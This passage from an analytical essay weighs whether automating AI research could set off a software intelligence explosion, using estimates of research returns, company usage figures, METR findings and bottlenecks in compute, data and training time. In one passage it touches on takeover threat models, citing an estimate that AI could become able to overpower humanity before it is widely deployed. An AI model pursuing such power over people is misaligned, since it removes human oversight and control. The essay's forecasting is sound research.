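They then raised the range to roughly 1 to 4, because measures of efficiency miss what language models gain from improvements after their main training and from entirely new abilities. But researchers' computing power was growing throughout this period, and that growth may explain some of the progress. To allow for frozen hardware, they lowered the range to roughly 0.5 to 2. The dividing line of 1 is in the middle of that range on a log scale, and they gave a software intelligence explosion a probability of 30% to 60% if hardware stays fixed and people don't intervene.

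Direct calculations for language models are just as fragile. Participants in one online discussion assumed that efficiency rises 3.5-fold a year while computing power for research rises fourfold and staff 1.6-fold, and that computing power accounts for 40% of research output. This makes r about 1.5 when all the inputs grow. If only the number of AI researchers can grow, r falls to 60% of that, or 0.9, and progress fades. One participant then suggested that the output of AI researchers rises with the square of training efficiency, which would double r to 1.8, enough for progress to explode.

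Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assume in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which makes their equivalent of r exactly 1. They also cite an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year when every part of training is counted, which would make r 2.1. Both invented worlds are well within the published uncertainty, so someone undecided between them before seeing these estimates should still be undecided.

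### How strong is the loop in 2026?

Eth and Davidson's condition applies once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback effects are already strong enough to sustain an acceleration without more people or chips, even though people still do much of the research.

Their calculation assumes, as above, that doubling research effort eventually doubles algorithmic efficiency. Doubling efficiency raises a model's score on Epoch's index by about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must roughly double research effort, or increase it by about 15% per point.

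To estimate the actual productivity gain per point, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Anthropic released the older model in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. Staff whom Anthropic surveyed in 2026 said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises effort by nearly half, so the feedback loop fades.

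The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say. Technical workers whom METR surveyed reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a doubling over 16 points would be only 4% per point. But the 9% from Cunningham and colleagues is an average over more than a year, and they think the effect of each point has been growing. If all of the fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, that would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. In a note published by METR, two members of the team call the calibration very loose and a first draft, and write that they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

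The companies' own figures show steep growth in how much AI they use. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff wrote their own code until 2023, then copied snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could edit whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude now writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company released its coding agent, and that code output per person has risen eightfold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. He guesses that the last rise came when staff gained access to GPT-6 Astra.

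These figures measure effort, though people often cite them as measures of progress. Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research, especially if agents write long-winded code. METR's investigation at Anthropic found that benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, a large speedup but much less than eightfold. The two-worlds example also shows that a huge increase in effort can count against the loop. If OpenAI really multiplied its effective research effort and progress sped up by somewhat less than a factor of two, r would be lower than the older estimates suggest. Cunningham and colleagues leave the 100-fold figure out of their calculation because spending on agents was probably still small compared with spending on staff and experiments. They may be right, but the total matters a lot and no company has published it.

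Evidence about the quality of AI's research is mixed. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its own researchers, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025. But METR also tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had already made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1% takes about 16 hours of skilled work, or $2,500. The models started from a recent record and could spend up to $10,000, enough to buy about a 4% improvement from human experts at that price. They made only small contributions, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

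*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples but may pick only the low-hanging ones. A company that first used agents on its code would then see a burst of improvement, followed by very little until the agents could make harder improvements. Naam's complaint that OpenAI's internal results lag behind the benchmark trends also supports this concern.

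### Observations that would separate the models

Progress speeds up in both worlds, because research effort rises as AI takes on more tasks, so the first speed-up isn't the decisive sign many people take it to be. If automation's only effect were to free researchers' time, automating a little under half of their tasks would produce METR's factor of 1.9. The speed-up is hardly any evidence about r. It is some evidence that AI is contributing, although heavier use of reinforcement learning could also explain part of it.

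The two worlds start to differ later, when AI does nearly all the research and the human contribution has stopped growing. Each doubling then takes less time than the last in the accelerating world and more time in the other. But the first three doublings in the accelerating world take about a month, three weeks and two and a half weeks, so outsiders who see a new model every few months might see all three at once.

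Earlier evidence would have to come from inside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of effort would give a current estimate of r. Public estimates of the computation used to train leading models have been poor since 2024, so outsiders can't estimate even the growth of efficiency.

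A company could go further by randomly giving teams different amounts of research labour and computing power to see which of the two speeds them up. Cunningham and colleagues think this would be expensive, but suggest using AI labour in place of people, or asking managers how much faster they would go with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both. If a company's computing power stopped growing and its algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the case for software progress on fixed hardware would be much stronger.

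### Compute, data and training time

The best reason to doubt a software intelligence explosion is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. A million AI researchers with no spare computing power would spend most of their time waiting. In 2024, OpenAI used an estimated 90% of its research computing on experiments and 10% on final training runs. Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that small experiments can sometimes stand in for large ones, as they did when OpenAI forecast parts of GPT-4's performance. AI researchers could also catch bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the answer is clear. These replies are reasonable, but nobody knows whether they are enough. Research that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that algorithms for pretraining (the stage in which a model learns from a large body of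 text) improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. If many new algorithms help only in larger training runs, r would be much lower with hardware held fixed.

Hardware will not really freeze, because the world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year. Over three months, however, that is only about 35%. A shortage of computing power is therefore a much better objection to a takeoff of weeks than to a takeoff of two or three years, during which AI's revenue could pay for a great many more chips. (Local opposition also stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first quarter of 2026.)

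AI may also improve some parts of its own training but not others. Suppose two steps each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls by almost half, but it can't fall much further until somebody improves the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and for a while it would look like the start of an explosion.

Data could be the step that AI struggles to speed up. If most algorithmic progress is progress in finding and filtering data, as one researcher cited by Cunningham and colleagues has argued, better code won't substitute for it. AI might learn to write its own practice problems, but this works best where a computer can check the answers. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think an acceleration in narrow, easily checked skills, such as programming and mathematics, is more likely in the near term than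 one across the whole economy. The AI research that matters for r may be narrow enough to accelerate anyway, but it would then be unclear whether the resulting systems were better at other tasks.

Finally, leading models take months to train. Eth and Davidson suppose that an initial run takes two months and that developers spend part of each efficiency gain on shortening the next run. If each run takes 0.9 times as long as the last, an unlimited number of generations fits into 20 months. If each takes 0.75 times as long, they fit into eight months. Davidson also estimates that retraining makes the period between full automation and superhuman AI up to three times longer. On these numbers, training time wouldn't prevent an explosion, but it could stretch a takeoff of a few months to about a year.

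### Does a takeoff of about a year count as abrupt?

A takeoff of this length falls between Yudkowsky's 2008 forecast and his two-year FOOM. How much a person should update depends on which of these she had in mind when she chose her prior. If she meant a small team that surprises the world in a week, the evidence from revenue and deep learning counts fully against her view. The fast takeoffs in Davidson's model don't weaken this evidence, because they happen inside large companies after years of heavy investment.

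If she meant the ordinary kind of late acceleration, the smooth record should not count for or against her view relative to a gradualist's. Her forecast is then much closer to Christiano's than their different terms make it seem. They agree about the years before automation and about the loop, but disagree about r and the bottlenecks.

The economic half of the definition still separates them. Davidson distinguishes what AI could do from what people have deployed it to do. He gave about a 15% chance that AI's effect on the economy would still be below $3 trillion a year when AI became able to overpower humanity. This could happen because companies might prefer to use their best models to build better ones, and because customers usually take years to reorganise their work. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance of an AI able to build its own successor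 by the end of 2028. If the revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI kept growing fourfold a year, it would be about $2.4 trillion by then, close to Davidson's $3 trillion threshold. With slower growth, a takeoff on Clark's schedule would begin after a decade of gradual progress, while AI was still a small part of the economy.
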